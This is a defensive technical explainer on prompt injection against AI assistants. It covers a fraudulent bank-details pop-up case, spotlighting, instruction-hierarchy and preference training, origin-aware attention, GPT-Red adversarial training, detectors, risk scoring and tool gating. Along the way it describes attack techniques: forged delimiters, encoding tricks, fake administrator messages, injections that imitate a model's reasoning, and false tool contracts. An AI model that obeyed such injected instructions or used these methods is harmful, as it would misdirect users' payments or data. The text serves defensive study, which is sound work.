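Suppose the assistant has been asked to pay a £5,000 invoice shown on the billing page, and a pop-up covers the lower half of the page. The pop-up says that the supplier has changed banks and gives an account ending in 4471. It has a "Confirm" button and a small cross in the corner. The request looks relevant because the assistant's task is to pay the invoice.

The application resizes the screenshot and extracts the text. It labels the account number as image-derived and records its position inside the pop-up. It then compares the pop-up with the DOM and finds no element for the number, the button or the cross. The whole pop-up is one linked picture, loaded from an advertising company's domain. This is an unusual way for a supplier to announce new bank details, but it doesn't prove fraud, since honest sites also use pictures as buttons.

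As a precaution, the model requests a click on the cross to close the pop-up. The application checks which element is at that point and finds the link around the picture, because the cross is only part of the image. Clicking it would open the advertiser's address, just as clicking "Confirm" would. The application blocks the click because the model specified a close button and the element is a link to another site.

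The assistant can read the invoice without touching the pop-up. The text underneath is in the DOM, so the application can extract it and check it against an image of the page taken with the pop-up removed. If the pop-up also blocks a download button, the application can ask the user to fetch the file. The payment goes to the account listed in the supplier record, ending in 0926, and the assistant tells the user that something on the page showed a different number.

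If the pop-up had been a proper dialog from the supplier's own domain, with a working close button, it would have passed all of these checks. Only the rule about the supplier record would then have stopped the payment to the new account.

If the company can reach the billing page only through a remote desktop, the application can extract the text but can't confirm what the pop-up is made of or what a click would activate. It is safest to run the checks on the remote machine, where the browser and its DOM are available. Otherwise, the assistant can read out the amount and due date and leave the pop-up to the user.

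## Marking untrusted content so that the model can tell it from instructions

The application uses the checks on pastes, pages and screenshots to label each piece of text, but it keeps those labels in its own records. The model can use them only if its input includes the same information.

The methods range from putting punctuation around the untrusted text to adding a non-text signal inside the network. A developer who uses a model through a vendor's API can apply the simplest ones. The others require retraining the model or changing its design.

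### Spotlighting

Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three methods in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In each, the application marks or transforms the untrusted text before putting it in the prompt. The system message explains the change and tells the model not to follow any instructions in that text. The table shows how each method changes the words "Invoice due Friday".

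| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiters around the text | `<<Invoice due Friday>>` |
| A marker between words | `Invoice^due^Friday` |
| Encoding, here in base64 | `SW52b2ljZSBkdWUgRnJpZGF5` |

Base64 is a standard way of rewriting data using letters, digits and a few symbols. Capable models can read it without a decoding tool.

The researchers generated 1,000 documents containing variations of one attack, which told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. They tested three OpenAI models, including the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Without a defence, about 50–60% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo. A warning in the system message barely helped, while delimiters cut the success rate by about half. Placing a marker between the document's words reduced the rate to 3.1% for summarising the document and 8% for answering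 questions about it. Encoding the document in base64 reduced the rates to 0% and 1.8% respectively.

The paper's headline result is a fall in attack success from above 50% to below 2%, though GPT-3.5 Turbo got below 2% only with encoding. This historical result covers only fixed attacks, because nobody rewrote the documents to get around the marks. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole answer, so a summary that mentioned the keyword in passing did not count.

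Delimiters are easy to forge. An attacker who knows that `>>` ends the document can put the same symbol in the middle of a web page, and whatever follows will appear to be outside the marked text. Hines and colleagues assume that attackers will eventually see the system message, and advise against using delimiters. A marker between words is harder to imitate if the application picks a new one for each call. Five random characters from a set of 30 give about 24 million possibilities. The application should also vary where it inserts the marker, because a marker that only replaces spaces would leave an attack written without spaces unmarked.

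Attackers can exploit some encodings too. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. An attacker can therefore submit an instruction already written in ROT13, and the application will turn it back into readable text when it encodes the input. Base64 is also reversible, but its output has no spaces and almost no punctuation, so it is hard for an attacker to find input that encodes to anything like a sentence.

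The main drawback of encoding is lower accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes when decoding, and its scores on standard language tasks fell sharply, while GPT-4's mostly did not. These mistakes also weaken the security result. The rates of 0% and 1.8% come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so some attacks may have failed only because the model garbled them. In the invoice case, a decoding error could change a digit in the amount.

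It is also unclear why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a special token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. This version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the injected phrases, while leaving the email clear enough to summarise. If so, the marker acted partly as noise, and an attack that depended less on particular phrases might survive it.

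### Training on privilege levels

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained one of OpenAI's models to rank sources, so that the ranking would not depend on a description in the prompt. System messages rank highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and tool outputs. Text from a tool, such as "Invoice due Friday", reaches the model unaltered inside a tool message, and the tags around the message show its rank.

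The training examples cover instructions that agree with higher-ranked ones and instructions that conflict with them. For agreement, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflict, they usually trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction had not been there. For web browsing, they trained another model to write injections that confused the original one, added these to search results, and trained the original model to answer the user's question anyway.

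The researchers applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a version that had only ordinary training. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than browsing. Describing the ranking in a system message worked much less well. The trained model also refused or ignored more harmless requests in two tests designed around borderline cases, such as safe requests that resemble attacks.

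The researchers treated every instruction in the results from browsing and other tools as one to ignore. But they note that an agent looking for a basketball score should follow a link that tells readers to click for the score. A checklist that the user has asked the assistant to follow raises the same problem.

An application can also lose the benefit of this training by putting text in the wrong message. Developers often write "Summarise the following text" and add the document to the same message, which gives the task and the document equal rank. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues recommend putting the task in the system message and the document in a separate one.

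### Structured queries and preference training

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, borrowed the idea of the parameterised query from databases. The application submits the task and the data as separate fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | When is the invoice due? |
| Data | Invoice due Friday |

A program then joins the fields using reserved tokens that mark where each one starts. It deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of those tokens, and repeats this until nothing changes, because a deletion can join the surrounding characters into another reserved token. An attacker therefore can't close the data field early, as they could with ordinary delimiters.

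The model still has to learn to treat the two fields differently. The researchers started with versions of Llama and Mistral, two open models, that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They left about half of the training examples unchanged and, in the other half, altered only those that included data. Into that data they inserted an instruction from another example, sometimes after a fake answer that made the first task look finished. The correct output was always the answer to the real prompt.

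Training makes the correct answer *y* more likely given the whole input *x*, by minimising the loss −log *p*(*y* | *x*). The table shows attack success rates on 208 test cases, before and after the defence.

| Attack | Llama | Llama with StruQ | Mistral | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain injected instruction | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Fake answer with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
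| Injection that another model writes and refines | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Injection with an ending found by gradient search | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

Gradient search uses the model's internal calculations to find a string, usually gibberish, that makes the attacker's desired output more likely. Attackers can rarely do this to a commercial model because they don't have access to those calculations. The attack that another model refined doesn't need that access, and it still succeeded against Mistral in more than a third of cases. The defence had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers. It also cut the success rate of attacks using near-copies of the real delimiters from up to 96% before training to at most 1% afterwards.

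*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) suggests that StruQ's training loss is partly responsible for the remaining weakness, because it rewards the correct answer but never shows the model a wrong one. In a classifier with a few categories, making one more likely makes the others less likely, but a language model has so many possible answers that training can make the correct one more likely without making the attacker's much less likely.

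Each SecAlign training example therefore contains an input with an injection, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Suppose the data field contains "Invoice due Friday" and a request for a poem about tea. The preferred answer is "Friday", and the rejected answer is the poem. Nobody has to judge the answers by hand, because the field that contained each instruction determines which one is right. The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises this loss:

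−log σ(β[*r*(*y*₊) − *r*(*y*₋)])

Here *y*₊ is the preferred answer and *y*₋ the rejected one. The value *r*(*y*) is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's current probability of giving answer *y* to its probability before this training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that controls the strength of the comparison. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

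In tests on five models, none of the handwritten attacks succeeded. Attacks found by automated search mostly succeeded in less than 10% of cases, under a quarter of the rate for StruQ. The training included only two simple handwritten attacks, so the resistance extended to attacks not used in training. However, *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents attacks that use knowledge of a model's internal structure to break defences of this type.

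SecAlign distinguishes only two levels of authority, trusted instructions and untrusted data. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends preference training to five levels. It also weights violations by severity, so a tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules counts for more than a conflict between two low levels.

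### Marks inside the network

Hines and colleagues compare prompt injection to a weakness in early telephone networks, which sent control tones along the same line as callers' voices. People learned to make free calls by imitating the tones, and telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Spotlighting and reserved tokens still put the signals that distinguish instructions from untrusted text in the same sequence as the text.

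Marking tokens inside the model comes closer to giving untrusted content a separate channel. Before processing a token, the model converts it into a vector, a long list of numbers. A segment embedding is an additional learned vector that the model adds to the vector of every token from a particular kind of message, so the word "Friday" has a different starting vector when it comes from a web page than when it comes from the user. ASIDE, a related method from 2025, rotates the vectors of data tokens instead, which requires no additional learned values. In both cases, the application specifies which tokens are data.

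A design from September 2026 also uses the source to limit how much one token can affect another. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, have the application give each token an origin number. The number is 0 for the developer's system message, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user's messages and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted outside content. The text from the billing page would look like this:

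| Token | Invoice | due | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin number | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The origin signal first enters at the input, where the model adds a learned vector for the origin to the token's usual vector. It enters again during attention, the step that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the model's processing of the current one. For a current token *i* and an earlier token *j*, the adjusted attention score is:

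*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d* + *B*(*rᵢ*, *rⱼ*)

The first part is the usual score, in which *qᵢ* and *kⱼ* are vectors computed from the two tokens and *d* is their dimension. The added value *B* depends only on the origin numbers, *rᵢ* and *rⱼ*. Before the last stage of training, the researchers set *B* to a large negative number, −δ, wherever the model's output or the user's text would draw on untrusted content, and to zero everywhere else. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so this divides an untrusted token's weight by *e*^δ relative to the others. A δ of 10, for example, would divide it by about 22,000.

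The application supplies the origin numbers separately from the text, so nothing written on the billing page can change its 3 to a 2. But the application can assign the wrong number. User messages normally get a 2, so a supplier's message pasted into the request would also get a 2 unless the interface had kept it separate.

The researchers tested the design on four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the injected attacks succeeded on Llama-3-8B. The SEP test cases came from the same collection as the injection training data, while the other three tests were new to the model.

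| Defence | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Random delimiters | 15.8% | 2.1% | 12.1% | 26.6% |
| SecAlign | 2.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning without the origin signal | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuning with the origin signal | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two fine-tuned versions did about equally well on SEP, but the one with the origin signal did better on unfamiliar attacks. The difference was largest on Mistral-7B, where PI-Attack succeeded in 17.8% of cases without the signal and 0.03% with it. The DataSentinel test has only 178 cases, so a difference of a few percentage points there represents very few attacks. The researchers also optimised two kinds of attack using full access to the Llama model's internals. These succeeded in less than 2% of cases, compared with about 50% against the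 undefended model.

Turning off the attention adjustment but keeping the origin vectors raised attack success on Llama to 68–90%, well above the rates with no defence. The adjustment therefore provides most of the protection in this design. The model had learned to work with both, so the result doesn't show that origin vectors are useless on their own.

Applying these results to a real assistant raises a more serious problem. In the training examples with injections, only the injected words were numbered 3, and the surrounding document was numbered 2. A real application receives the billing page without the attack marked, so it would have to give the whole page a 3. The model would have little access to the invoice amount. If the page got a 2 instead, the model could read the amount but would lose the protection.

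Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate content in the untrusted category as strongly as it suppresses attacks. They suggest using more categories, or a weaker adjustment combined with a detector. The Llama model did about as well as the original on a test of general usefulness, but that test used ordinary requests, so it gives little indication of how well the model can answer questions about an untrusted page.

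### GPT-Red and adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks and rewards it for resisting them, but the model can remain vulnerable to attacks that were not in its training data. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) described an attempt to keep producing new attacks by training an attacker model against defender models that were learning at the same time.

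Each round starts with an ordinary task for an agent, such as searching for a document or writing code. The training system chooses somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, usually a single tool result, and gives the attacker a goal such as obtaining a private key. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by altering something an outsider couldn't reach. The defender then continues its task from the point where the injection appears.

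The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task. Without the second condition, a defender could do well by refusing to do anything. The researchers used many defenders because an attacker that faced only one tended to repeat a narrow set of tricks. The final run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

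GPT-Red's early attacks were crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later ones included search results that imitated the defender's reasoning, which the defender continued as if it were its own. Ye and colleagues independently discovered the same attack, and it fits their finding that the style of a passage can influence a model more than the tags around it.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. In one of the paper's examples, a search result contains an instruction for the agent to add a line to the agenda for a children's sports camp, saying that registration fees must go to a particular bank account. GPT-5.1 added the line, but GPT-5.6 identified the instruction as an injection and left the line out.

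OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in several ways:

- It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back some datasets and all agentic coding tasks. Across these tests, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.
- GPT-Red wrote new attacks for scenarios from a 2025 public competition. Less than 4% of its attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6.
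- OpenAI reran attacks that people had written for the same competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, after the researchers corrected one grading error.
- In chats where the attack imitated the model's reasoning, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks. GPT-5.1, which had training on the instruction hierarchy but not on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 5.2%.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the same attacker supplied much of the training and test material. The perfect score on human attacks is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 would resist new attacks that the same people aimed at it. The lowest score on the held-out tests is more worrying, because nearly half of the attacks in that test succeeded. OpenAI had selected some of these attacks for their strength, and it warns that scoring errors prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

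GPT-Red also had less training on attacks that use images or span several messages. The researchers hope that stronger attackers will keep producing stronger defenders, but say "robustness remains far from solved".

### The limits of a correct mark

Training a model to weigh text by its source makes labelling mistakes more serious. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that once an application gives content a privileged tag, the model's training leads it to give that content more influence. If the application labels a supplier's message as the user's, the instruction hierarchy raises the priority of any instructions in that message.

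Attackers can also write a false source into the content itself. In a test on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red persuaded the agent to cut an item's price to $0.50 by sending a message with invented details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. An application can guard against this by taking the sender's identity from its own records and ignoring any claim about identity in the message.

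Even when the mark is correct, the model may still follow instructions in the marked text. Random delimiters show exactly where the untrusted text begins and ends, and an attacker can't easily guess them. Yet in tests by Zhang, Huang and Gu, injections inside such delimiters succeeded in up to 26.6% of cases. On Math-Tutor, they succeeded more often than with no defence. Injections are less likely to succeed with SecAlign and GPT-5.6, but the model's response still depends on what it has learned. The origin signal can directly reduce the text's influence, but this makes the text harder to use.

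The model cannot disregard everything marked untrusted, because it needs the invoice amount, which has the same mark as a new account number on the same page. The model may correctly recognise the source of the new number and still put it in a payment request, which the application then has to refuse.

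## Raising the risk estimate when a suspicious channel appears

A label records where a piece of text came from, and it doesn't change if the text turns out to be suspicious. The application therefore also needs an estimate that can change, such as a risk score, which is the probability that somebody wrote the content to steer the assistant. The application updates this score as content arrives. For example, the supplier's billing page deserves less trust after a check finds a hidden sentence on it, and the account number deserves more after the user confirms it by telephone.

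The label sets the starting risk score. A page on the supplier's usual domain might start low and an email from a stranger higher, and each new piece of evidence moves the score up or down. The score has to last as long as the text stays in the model's input. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which hostile text enters through an early, harmless-looking read and affects an action several steps later. If the score faded with time, it could be at its lowest when the agent was about to make the payment.

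Risk also adds up over a task. If an assistant reads twenty pages and each has a 0.1% chance of carrying an injection, the chance that at least one does is about 2%, assuming the chances are independent.

### Evidence from the channel and from the wording

Some evidence comes from the channel, including whether a stranger could have written in this part of the page, whether the text was hidden from visitors, and whether the domain is new or different from the one in the supplier record. Other evidence comes from the wording, such as commands, text addressed to an AI system, or a request unrelated to the user's task.

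The attacker chooses every word of a message and can rewrite it with almost no effort. Changing the evidence about the channel is usually harder. An attacker who stops hiding the text risks a person noticing it, and one who wants to use the supplier's real domain has to break into the supplier's site. Some attackers will succeed. A trusted domain is also weak evidence that a customer review posted there is safe, so the application should check who could write in that part of the page.

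Wording can still justify more suspicion. Legitimate invoices rarely contain instructions to an AI system, and many attackers reuse known templates that a filter can catch.

### What detectors can and cannot measure

Prompt Shields is a text classifier that Microsoft trained on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating. Developers use it through Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's text-screening service. When it flags something, the application has to block the prompt or take some other defensive action. Security staff can also see the alerts in Microsoft Defender and compare them with other incidents.

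A detector's performance can be described by its recall, which is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items it flags. Microsoft gives neither figure for Prompt Shields in its account of these defences, though it calls the tool probabilistic and says that detecting injections with certainty is still an open research problem. A developer would need to measure both on the kind of content the application receives.

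False alarms can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *SIEVE*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, tested a detector based on the small language model DeBERTa on AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks with planted attacks. The detector cut the average attack success rate from 12.0% to 2.3%, but with no attack present, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 89.7% to 53.6%. This may be partly because an agent task involves many tool results, each of which could trigger a false alarm. At a rate of 1% per result, a task with twenty results has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

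Microsoft has also developed TaskTracker, which looks for injections in the model's internal activations instead of the text. That requires access to the activations, which most developers who use a vendor's API don't have.

AgentSentry works from outside the model. Each time a tool returns something, AgentSentry restores a saved copy of the agent's state and reruns the next decision several times, without carrying out any actions. The reruns use different versions of the user's request and the outside content. One removes apparent instructions from the outside content but keeps the facts the task needs. If the model no longer proposes the same action, the instructions probably caused the original one. AgentSentry combines the results from a few neighbouring steps into a score, so a gradual shift can also raise it. It then cleans the content and lets the task continue.

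AgentSentry was tested on AgentDojo with three commercial or open models accessed through an API. No attack succeeded in the evaluated cases, and the false-alarm rate on harmless tasks was between 2.1% and 5.2%. These rates don't apply directly to pasted text, because AgentSentry assumes that the attacker cannot control the user's request. A false account number could also remain after the cleaning if the page presented it as a plain fact.

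### How often an alarm is right

If injections are rare, most of even an accurate detector's alarms will be false. The example below uses a starting rate of one injected page in 124,000, from the Common Crawl count. The other values are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages that carry an injection | 8 per million | Measured |
| Injected pages that the detector flags | 99% | Assumed |
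| Harmless pages that the detector flags | 1% | Assumed |
| How much likelier hidden text is on an injected page | 100 times | Assumed |

In a million pages, the detector flags nearly all of the 8 injected ones, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. About one in 1,260 flagged pages is injected.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer and makes it easy to add more evidence. It multiplies the odds of an injection by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the evidence appears on injected pages than on harmless ones:

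new odds = old odds × P(evidence | injection) / P(evidence | no injection)

The starting odds are about 0.000008. An alarm multiplies them by 99, because the detector flags 99% of injected pages and 1% of the others. Hidden text multiplies them by another 100, which gives odds of 0.079. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, or 0.079/1.079, which is about 7%.

A developer may find it simpler to add logarithms. In powers of ten, the page starts at −5.1, and the alarm and the hidden text each add 2, for a total of −1.1. Each new signal adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and the developer can see in the log which signals produced the score.

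Real detectors often have higher false-alarm rates than the one in the example. At the 1.35% rate of Chen and colleagues' small detector, only about one alarm in 1,700 would be correct, even if the detector caught every injection. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 14%, about one in 17,500 would be correct.

### When a question is worth asking

The calculation for the pasted invoice, which weighed a £1 question against a £5,000 loss, works for any action. If a successful injection would cost the user *L* and its probability is *p*, acting without asking has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Asking costs only the interruption, *c*, provided the user always catches the attack. The assistant should therefore ask when

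*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

With a cost of 1 and a loss of 1,000, the threshold is a probability of 1 in 1,000. The same assumed values then lead to these decisions:

| Evidence about the page | Probability of an injection | Expected loss without asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0008% | 0.008 | No |
| Detector alarm | 0.079% | 0.79 | No |
| Hidden text | 0.080% | 0.80 | No |
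| Alarm and hidden text | 7.3% | 73 | Yes |

Neither signal alone justifies a question, though each comes close. Asking at every alarm would cost about 10,000 per million pages and prevent losses of about 7,900. Whether to ask also depends on the action. An alarm alone would justify a question before the £5,000 payment, but even both signals together would not justify one for a summary in which a mistake would cost the user only 10.

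The same reasoning applies to milder responses. A response that costs *c* and stops a share *q* of attacks is worthwhile when *q* × *p* × *L* > *c*. The costs and shares in this table are assumptions, and the loss is still 1,000.

| Response | Cost | Share of attacks stopped | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a second model check the content | 0.01 | 50% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Strip the suspicious text | 0.1 | 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
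| Withhold a tool that the task may need | 0.5 | 100% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Ask the user | 1 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Logging doesn't stop an attack by itself, but it takes so few resources that the application can log all outside content. Withholding a tool that the task clearly doesn't need has almost no downside, so the application can do it without waiting for an alarm. For the billing page, hidden text alone would justify stripping the hidden block, running a second check and withholding the tool for sending mail. If the second check also raised an alarm, the assistant would ask the user before paying.

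### How much the example depends on its assumptions

The ratio of 100 for hidden text is optimistic. Even if every injected page had hidden text, it could be 100 times as common there as on harmless pages only if at most 1% of harmless pages had it. Many ordinary websites hide menus and descriptions for screen readers, so the ratio can't be that high for hidden text in general. It might be that high for text that no click reveals and that has no apparent purpose.

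Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the two signals are independent on harmless pages and on injected ones, which is probably false. A detector may flag harmless screen-reader text because it reads like commands, and the hidden-text check will flag the same words. Suppose the detector's false-alarm rate is 10% on harmless pages with hidden text, instead of 1%. The alarm then multiplies the odds by only 9.9, and the final probability is 0.8% instead of 7.3%. That is still high enough to justify a question, but a third signal with the same cause would raise it very little.

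The starting rate could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the count by Khodayari and colleagues is a lower bound. It could be too high because most of the injections they found would never cause a user a loss of 1,000, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 sought secrets such as access keys. If only 1 in 1,000 injected pages could cause that loss, the probability of such an attack after both signals would be about 0.008%. The expected loss would be 0.08, so the assistant shouldn't ask.

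The pages an assistant opens are also not a random sample of the web. The starting rate should be higher for a link in an unexpected payment request, or for mail addressed to one victim, than for a page from an archive. If 1 in 10,000 messages to an accounts department were a fraudulent payment request, an alarm from the original detector would by itself raise the probability to about 1%, well above the threshold.

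Fraudulent requests often read like honest ones. If the detector caught only 20% of them, an assistant following the rule would not ask about the other 80%, because each message without an alarm would have an expected loss of only about 0.08. The new account number is a better signal. Few suppliers change banks in a given month, so fraud must make up a much larger share of messages about new bank details than of mail in general. If even 1 in 100 of those messages were fraudulent, the assistant should ask about every one, whatever its wording.

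Better data would help, but it is slow to collect because attacks are rare. At 8 per million, a developer would have to review about 1.25 million random pages to find ten injections. It is easier to compare how often each signal appears in harmless content with how often it appears in planted attacks, and use the ratio. Planted attacks may differ from real ones, so the resulting estimate can probably distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000, but not much smaller differences.

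### Can reassuring wording lower a score?

If an alarm raises the score, then by Bayes' rule the absence of an alarm must lower it. In the example, the detector raises no alarm on 1% of injected pages and 99% of harmless ones, so the absence of an alarm divides the odds of injection by 99. The score for a page with suspicious hidden text would then fall almost exactly to the starting rate. An attacker could cancel the evidence from the hiding by wording the hidden text carefully to avoid an alarm.

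One answer is to give each channel a minimum score that no wording can reduce. A page with unexplained hidden text would keep its 0.08% score however polite the text was. The reason for this rule is that the 99% recall figure describes attacks written without knowledge of the detector. If attackers can revise their text until half of it gets through, the absence of an alert only halves the odds of an attack, and if they can always get through, it is no evidence of safety. The EchoLeak email got past a classifier because it read like instructions to a person, and its author would have gained even more if the wording had also made the channel look safer.

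The argument against the floor is that it discards real evidence. Many injections on the public web come from people who copied a template and never tested it, and for those attacks, a detector finding nothing is good evidence that the risk is low. Most pages with odd hidden text are also harmless. If the floor sends all of them to the user for approval, people will start approving them without reading the questions, and the floor will no longer protect them.

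A floor seems justified for payments, outgoing mail and any other action an attacker would put effort into triggering. For a summary with no tools attached, the application can reasonably let the detector lower the score. Evidence outside the attacker's control, such as an exact match with the supplier record or a telephone call to a known number, should be able to reduce the floor. A sentence on the page stating that the supplier has verified the new account should not.

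### Checking only what the plan leaves open

SIEVE, a system by Liang and colleagues, runs its resource-intensive checks only on actions that simple rules can't settle. Before the agent reads any outside content, a model turns the user's request into a graph of expected tool calls. For each argument, the graph records a fixed value from the request, a named field in an earlier tool's result, or just an earlier result as a whole. Ordinary code compares each proposed call with the graph. If the call and all its arguments match, the call runs without another check.

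A call that departs from the graph, or that takes a value from somewhere in free text, goes to a second stage. This stage gives four scores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

score = 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × relevance + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − tool risk)

Necessity is a model's judgement of whether the task needs the action. Relevance compares the user's request with the agent's own justification. Source is a value for the reliability of the place the information came from. Tool risk is a fixed value that reaches 1.0 for moving money. SIEVE approves an action that scores 0.8 or more, blocks one that scores 0.5 or less, and asks the user about any action that scores in between.

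On 320 attacks from AgentLure, a benchmark in which the agent has to take details of its task from outside content, SIEVE reduced the attack success rate from 33.1% to 5.9%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 97.5% of tasks with SIEVE and 100% without it. Liang and colleagues also found that SIEVE made 43% fewer second-stage calls and took about a quarter less time than a version that sent every action to the second stage, with the same completion rate. These results suggest that careful checks are practical if an application runs them selectively.

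The weights, however, give the attacker's words a lot of influence. A judging model estimates necessity by reading the history, including any hostile text, and that text can also shape the agent's justification. Necessity and justification together carry 0.8 of the weight. If both reach 1, the policy approves a payment even when the source value is 0 and the tool is the riskiest available. A floor based on the channel would prevent this. Liang and colleagues tested the weakness by having a model that knew the scoring policy rewrite each attack once, and the success rate rose only to 7.5%. This is a mild test, since a real attacker can keep trying.

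SIEVE also checks actions more closely when the plan is unclear, not when the channel is suspicious. If the graph specifies the account field of the supplier's invoice, a false number in that field will match the plan and skip the second stage. The application could fix this by sending any action that uses content above a certain risk score to the second stage. It would still need to calculate that score separately because SIEVE's own score, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, isn't a calibrated probability and so can't be used as *p* in the rule about asking.

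All 19 successful attacks in the main AgentLure test happened because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an email, calendar event or other outside source, and the attacker had replaced those instructions completely. In one case, a calendar event told the agent to share a budget file with an outsider, and nothing in the agent's history showed what the event had originally contained. The agent needed to check the instructions against an independent record, as the assistant does when it compares an account number with the approved supplier's, because more analysis of the same text wouldn't have helped.

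### Hiding dangerous tools

A high score can also limit what the assistant is able to attempt. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which hides a dangerous tool from the model until the task needs it and somebody has authorised its use. Each tool has a contract that lists what it requires, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. The system searches for the cheapest sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal, using this cost:

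path cost = number of steps + λ × total risk

Low, medium and high-risk tools have risk values of 0, 1 and 4. At the default λ of 2, a high-risk tool adds as much to a path's score as eight extra steps, so the system will choose a much longer path to avoid one. When the best path includes a payment, the system hides the payment tool until a trusted step, such as user confirmation, has recorded approval. If no trusted step can provide approval, the system keeps the tool hidden and asks for help.

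Iyer and Babu compared this gate with a simpler method that shows the model only the next useful tool, without considering risk. They tested seven hosted models on 80 tasks, with three versions of each attack and a registry of 100 simulated tools. For every model, the attacker's high-risk call went through in 25% of trials with the simpler method and in none with the gate. The results were identical across models because a quarter of the tasks offered a dangerous shortcut, which the simpler method always exposed and the gate never did. The experiment shows that a model can't call a tool the application has withheld, but it doesn't show how well developers could write contracts for messier real tasks.

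The protection fails if outside content can forge the approval, and the benchmark sometimes treats an action as approved on weak evidence. For example, reading an email is enough to mark its deletion as approved. The gate also doesn't check the arguments of an authorised tool, so after the user approves a payment, an injection can still change the account number.

It also does not use a risk score for content, though the two would be easy to combine. If the application found hidden text on the billing page after the user had approved the payment, it could cancel the approval, hide the payment tool again and ask the user to confirm the exact account and amount.

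*The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (2026), by the same two researchers, describes a weakness in their own method. The gate accepts every contract as true, though some may come from the makers of third-party plug-ins. An attacker could publish a false contract in which a high-risk tool appears to complete the user's task in one step. The gate would then prefer this one-step path and show the tool to the model. In tests on eight high-risk tools, this attack succeeded every time. Changing only the risk label failed when the tool wasn't already on a path to the goal, so the description of what a tool does matters more than its risk label.

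Their remedy, ContractGuard, checks who signed each contract, compares its contents with a trusted copy, and discards any effect of the tool that the contract didn't declare. The researchers tried all 256 combinations of the changes in their attack model against each tool. None succeeded with all three checks in place, but removing only the last check let attacks through. The guarantee depends on the trusted copy being correct and protected from the attacker. The office assistant's developer should therefore keep the official list of tools and their effects, and shouldn't let a plug-in or a fetched page edit it.

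### Lockdown Mode and "Elevated Risk" labels

Commercial products have so far relied on simpler, fixed warnings and restrictions for features that connect to the outside world. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one of each, both launched on 13 February.

The "Elevated Risk" label marks certain features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding assistant Codex. When a developer gives Codex network access, the settings page shows the label and explains the risks and when the access is appropriate. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once its protections are good enough for general use, and to change which features carry it as risks change. The label reflects OpenAI's judgement of a feature and doesn't respond to anything suspicious on a particular page, so a user who has accepted the warning once may not get another when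 the danger rises.

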